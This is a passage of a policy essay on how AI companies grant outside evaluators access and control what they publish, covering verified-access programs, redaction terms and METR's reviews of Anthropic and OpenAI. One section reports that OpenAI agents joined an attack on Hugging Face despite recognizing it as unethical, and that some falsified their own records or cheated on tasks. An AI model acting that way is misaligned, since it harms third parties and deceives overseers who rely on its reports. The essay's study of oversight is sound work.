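However, one of the authors worked at OpenAI, others were well-known security researchers, and OpenAI answered them. OpenAI did not reply to the MIT researchers who emailed it about their plans, and Feffer and colleagues got no reply when they asked several developers for permission. A procedure that begins with asking the company is fair only if the company answers everyone.

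### Verified access for security and biology

In 2026, companies began to give some vetted users more freedom, largely because safeguards were interfering with the work of legitimate professionals. In February, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who verify their identity use its models for security work that the safeguards might otherwise interrupt. They must still follow the usage policy. Anthropic opened a similar program in April for professionals who look for vulnerabilities or test networks. That month, OpenAI also released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to vetted organizations.

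These programs amount to a partial technical safe harbor. The company learns who the user is before suspicious prompts arrive, and its systems then treat those prompts differently than if an unknown user had sent them. This is the most difficult part of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, and companies now do it for paying customers.

However, the programs mainly serve people who use a model as a tool, such as a security consultant looking for flaws in a hospital's network or a biologist studying a virus. A psychologist who wants to test the model itself, for example to learn how a chatbot talks to teenagers about self-harm, has no obvious program to join. The company also decides whom to admit and can withdraw access, without the independent appeal that the 2024 proposal called for.

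Admission to an access program can also bring new restrictions. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organizations a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic at first required them to keep their findings inside the program. It relaxed the requirement in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

A company could add a status to the same system for people who test its models. Users would verify their identity and give the topics and dates of their study, and the company would mark their accounts so that employees see the status before suspending them. People without a university affiliation, such as freelance artists, could also apply, since they can prove their identity with a passport.

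An identity check would stop fewer false claims than requiring an institution's backing. If it stopped 90 in 100 false claims in the hypothetical example, about 100 would remain alongside the 100 true ones. That would be too risky for research on pathogens, where the company could reasonably require an institution's backing. An identity check would probably be enough for research on self-harm, biased advice or copied artwork, where a misuser gains much less from a little extra time, and researchers could then apply without a university's permission.

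## Who decides what evaluators may publish

A company can promise not to sue a researcher or close their account and still keep the results from the public. Many outside evaluators agree in advance that the company may delay their report, cut parts of it or block its publication. These terms matter most to evaluators with special access, who usually have a duty of confidentiality to the company.

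### Publication terms from most to least free

| Terms | What the company may do | Nearest real example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Hear about the findings before the public does | Anthropic's disclosure policy, which also asks researchers to coordinate the timing |
| Fixed delay | Take an agreed time to fix the flaw | The EU's Code of Practice, normally up to 30 business days |
| Review for factual errors | Point out mistakes, without influencing the conclusions | The procedure that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends |
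| Redaction of listed secrets | Remove details of the kinds named in the agreement | METR's recent terms at Anthropic, though these cover any non-public information |
| Company approval | Block the report or insist on changes | Anthropic's terms for evaluators it has not worked with before |
| Full confidentiality | Keep all the findings private | OpenAI's bug bounties for biological risks |

Suppose the university team that found self-harm instructions in 200 of 5,000 replies had signed one of these agreements. If it required only notice or a fixed delay, the team could publish the whole study. If it allowed a factual review, the company might show that the team had misread 15 replies, and the team would lower its figure from 4% to 3.7%. If it listed secrets the team couldn't publish, the company might remove the wording of the most effective prompts. The public would still learn roughly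 how often the chatbot failed in all these cases, but an approval clause would let the company suppress the figure.

Anthropic's disclosure policy for security flaws leaves researchers relatively free to publish. According to CyberScoop, the company supports researchers' right to publish and asks "only to coordinate on the timing". But researchers must also not tell anyone about a flaw without "notice" from the company. If Anthropic never gave that notice, a careful researcher might wait indefinitely. A firm deadline, such as the 90 days customary in software security, would make the policy safer for researchers.

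OpenAI's biological bounties are at the restrictive end. In its 2025 programs for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, a non-disclosure agreement covered participants' prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company. Secrecy seems justified for a working jailbreak and the resulting answers about pathogens, but less so for the bare fact that the safeguards failed, especially after the company has fixed them.

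Outsiders often can't tell which terms an evaluator has accepted. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. METR is unusual in describing its terms at the top of its reports.

### How METR's terms at Anthropic changed

METR published three reviews of Anthropic's work in the autumn of 2026, under two sets of terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They began it before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators in October, under older terms that let the company veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers clarified some wording and improved their methodology in response to its comments, but changed none of their conclusions.

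METR's two November reports came out under freer terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto the publication of conclusions by METR's embedded team. The company could still redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In its report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

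The review conducted under stricter terms had no redactions, while the one under freer terms was heavily redacted, probably because the evaluators had different levels of access. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, but the November team saw extensive unpublished data and so had much more confidential information that it could reveal. The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness, since a company could avoid redactions altogether by showing evaluators very little.

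Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR publicly disagreed with it about the early warning threshold. METR also saw that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible.

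METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The exact method of measurement might be a trade secret, but the company's doubt about its own headline claim was hardly a trade secret, and readers of the public report needed to know about it.

### The Reuters investigation of October 13, 2026

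Two days before Anthropic announced METR's new access, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported a dispute over publication rights. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would expose trade secrets, or that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals.

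The two sides were also discussing other restrictions. One was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. This might catch someone copying files, but staff may speak less frankly to an evaluator while a colleague is watching. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. METR has since worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such rule presumably applies to individuals. Even so, METR is small and would struggle to keep two teams apart. It would also lose the benefit of having one person compare the two companies' safeguards.

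A third person, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. That overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, in METR's study of research speed, published three weeks later, the evidence that AI was making Anthropic faster could also have helped a competitor become faster.

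Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that until at least October 5, both companies wanted strict control. By October 8, according to one of the sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The evaluators' demands are less well documented, but they presumably wanted contracts that matched the companies' public promises.

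Anthropic and OpenAI both made broad promises. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's document of September 22 also recognized the need to protect confidential information and intellectual property.

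OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts. This broadly matches its September document, although a company that can remove any non-public detail has considerable influence over a report even without approving it.

Anthropic's reply is harder to reconcile with its promise. The company said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. An inexperienced evaluator may well misread the data, but Anthropic could correct factual errors without a right to approve the report. Accenture was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, and so the first firm to get the access Amodei described. It would presumably count as new,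 in which case it may have lacked the editorial freedom he promised.

In its reply, Anthropic also overstated its established partners' freedom to publish. A week later, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although METR had worked with the company for at least a year. Anthropic did not use the veto, so it may have been describing its usual practice, but an evaluator negotiating a critical report has to consider what the contract allows.

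Accounts of the Reuters story disagree on whether evaluators may publish confidential information without the company's consent. According to Stan, a contract that Reuters saw allows this, while Radar Digital reports that some contracts forbid it. Radar Digital's version fits much better with the redaction rights that METR has disclosed.

The story depends on anonymous sources and mostly describes negotiating positions, which are often more extreme than the final terms. But neither company denied wanting some control, and Anthropic confirmed that it kept a right of approval in some cases.

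### METR's August 2026 report as a test

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what OpenAI let evaluators publish about an embarrassing incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

OpenAI gave METR good access for an investigation of this length. METR received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. It was also able to question nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had restricted, or search the company's systems directly.

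The team therefore depended on OpenAI to choose the data. On the first two visits it had only about 285 transcripts to work with. After METR noted in a draft that its data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team had already seen. METR then picked 100 messages at random and searched for the transcripts of the agents that had sent them. It concluded that its collection covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is useful because an evaluator who asks only whether individual files are complete may overlook files the company never handed over.

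OpenAI read the report before publication and could redact any non-public information. METR describes several things that it withheld or limited:

- **The agents' own words.** METR's private report quoted their reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets.
- **Training.** OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. A note in square brackets marks the gap.
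- **Numbers and names.** OpenAI cut some quantitative detail about the data, and METR replaced part of one agent's name with a bracketed word.

OpenAI cited intellectual property for all of these. That reason is plausible for the training details but less convincing for the limit on quotations, since another seventy short extracts would do little to help anyone copy the model by distillation. The extracts might reveal something about its training, but in that case OpenAI could have objected to particular ones instead of limiting the total.

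The published report kept much that was unflattering to OpenAI. METR reported that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, and that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly took part. It also reported that agents had falsified parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts, and that many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which led them to look for ways to cheat. At the top of the report, METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

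The agreed scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. METR could investigate seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. It could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes, or how the behavior had arisen in training. The period under review ended on July 13, before the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI discussed those later events at Black Hat, a security conference, but METR had no opportunity to check its account. To OpenAI's credit, it had agreed from the start that METR could publish the scope, so readers can see what METR did not examine.

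METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, METR admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected its judgment during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission makes those conclusions more believable, but readers can't tell what an evaluator without that worry would have written.

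Other researchers also cannot repeat the analysis. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found several mistakes in the model's work and expects it missed others. If OpenAI released even a small random sample of transcripts, with sensitive details removed, other researchers could look for such errors.

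The arrangement largely passed the test. The public learned the details of serious failures ten days after the team's last visit. But OpenAI had already disclosed the attack and had reasons to appear cooperative. A company might use the same redaction rights differently if the evaluator had found something that nobody outside the company knew about.

### Why some findings should stay secret

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of what evaluators see. The clearest reason is that some details, such as the gaps in a monitoring system, would help attackers. A company may need time to fix a flaw, and it may need to keep the details secret for years if there is no fix.

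Secrecy about training and computing power is more contentious. Anthropic describes this information as commercially sensitive and told METR that its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company benefits from keeping rivals behind, but people who worry that AI is advancing too fast also have reason not to publish methods that would speed it up. Without some protection for these secrets, companies would probably show evaluators less.

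User data is a simpler matter. An evaluator who examines how a chatbot responds to suicidal users may read real conversations, but nobody needs the users' names or hometowns to judge the result. The names of outside businesses involved in an incident are also unnecessary for this. METR left out some of the search terms OpenAI had used to select transcripts because they named services that nobody had publicly linked to the attack.

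None of this justifies giving a company the right to redact "any non-public information". Every new finding is non-public until someone publishes it, including a finding that the company ignored its own safety rules. Under such a clause, an evaluator can publish a new finding that embarrasses the company only if the company chooses not to redact it.

### Rules that would limit abusive redaction

A better contract would include a closed list of grounds for removing material. The company could remove attack methods that still work, specified details of training and computing power, personal data, and other organizations' confidential information. It could not remove material to protect its reputation or share price. The list would need careful drafting, since "information useful to competitors" could cover almost any account of how a company works. The company should also have to name a ground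 for each cut, which would have required OpenAI to explain why a particular quotation was sensitive.

Evaluators should mark each redaction in the text and describe it as fully as secrecy allows. METR did this in August with brackets, and in November with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Marks show readers where an argument is missing a step, and they discourage unnecessary redactions because a page full of marks looks bad for the company. However, METR found that some of the November redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret.

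A deadline would stop a company from using its review to delay a report. METR's verdict on the models Anthropic had as of July 15 appeared on November 5, about 16 weeks later. It is not clear how much of that time Anthropic's review took, but *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion about an AI company can go out of date within weeks. The contract could give the company 14 days to request cuts, after which the evaluator could publish. It could allow a longer delay only for passages about a dangerous flaw that the company had not yet fixed.

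If the company and the evaluator disagree about a cut, someone else should decide. The arbiter would need permission to read the secret, enough expertise to understand it and no financial interest in the outcome. A government testing institute might be suitable, or a small panel that both sides had chosen before the work began. During arbitration, the evaluator could publish the rest of the report with the passage marked as missing, then restore it if the arbiter ruled in the evaluator's favor. Otherwise, a company could use arbitration to delay the whole report.

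As another check, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests publishing a redacted version of the report but giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. Directors could then see whether managers had removed bad news. But directors also care about the share price, so a regulator would be the better safeguard.

Companies' own safety reports need similar checks. For a 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report, and METR commented on the company's redaction choices. For the February 2026 report, METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence it had relied on. An outside reader who sees both versions could easily notice a discrepancy like the one over the factor of two, so it would be sensible for companies to allow this comparison routinely.

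Evaluators should also have an unconditional right to say that something is missing and whether it matters. METR already does this in much of its work, such as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is probably the easiest safeguard for companies to provide, and a company that refuses it is hard to trust.

It would help if evaluators could also say which way the missing evidence pointed. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence, six suggesting that a model is dangerous and four suggesting that it is safe. If the company removes five of the six, readers see one worrying sign and four reassuring ones, and a warning from the evaluator looks exaggerated. A sentence saying that the missing evidence suggested danger would correct that impression without revealing the evidence itself.

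These rules cover what a company removes, but not what an evaluator softens to stay on good terms with the company. Publishing each version of a report would expose some of the softening. After revising its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) released both the original and the update, with an appendix on the differences. A similar record of the changes OpenAI requested in August would let readers judge whether the edits to tone weakened the report. It would not reveal criticisms that the evaluators left out of the first draft. Evaluators will have less reason to omit criticism if the company can't decide whether to invite them back.
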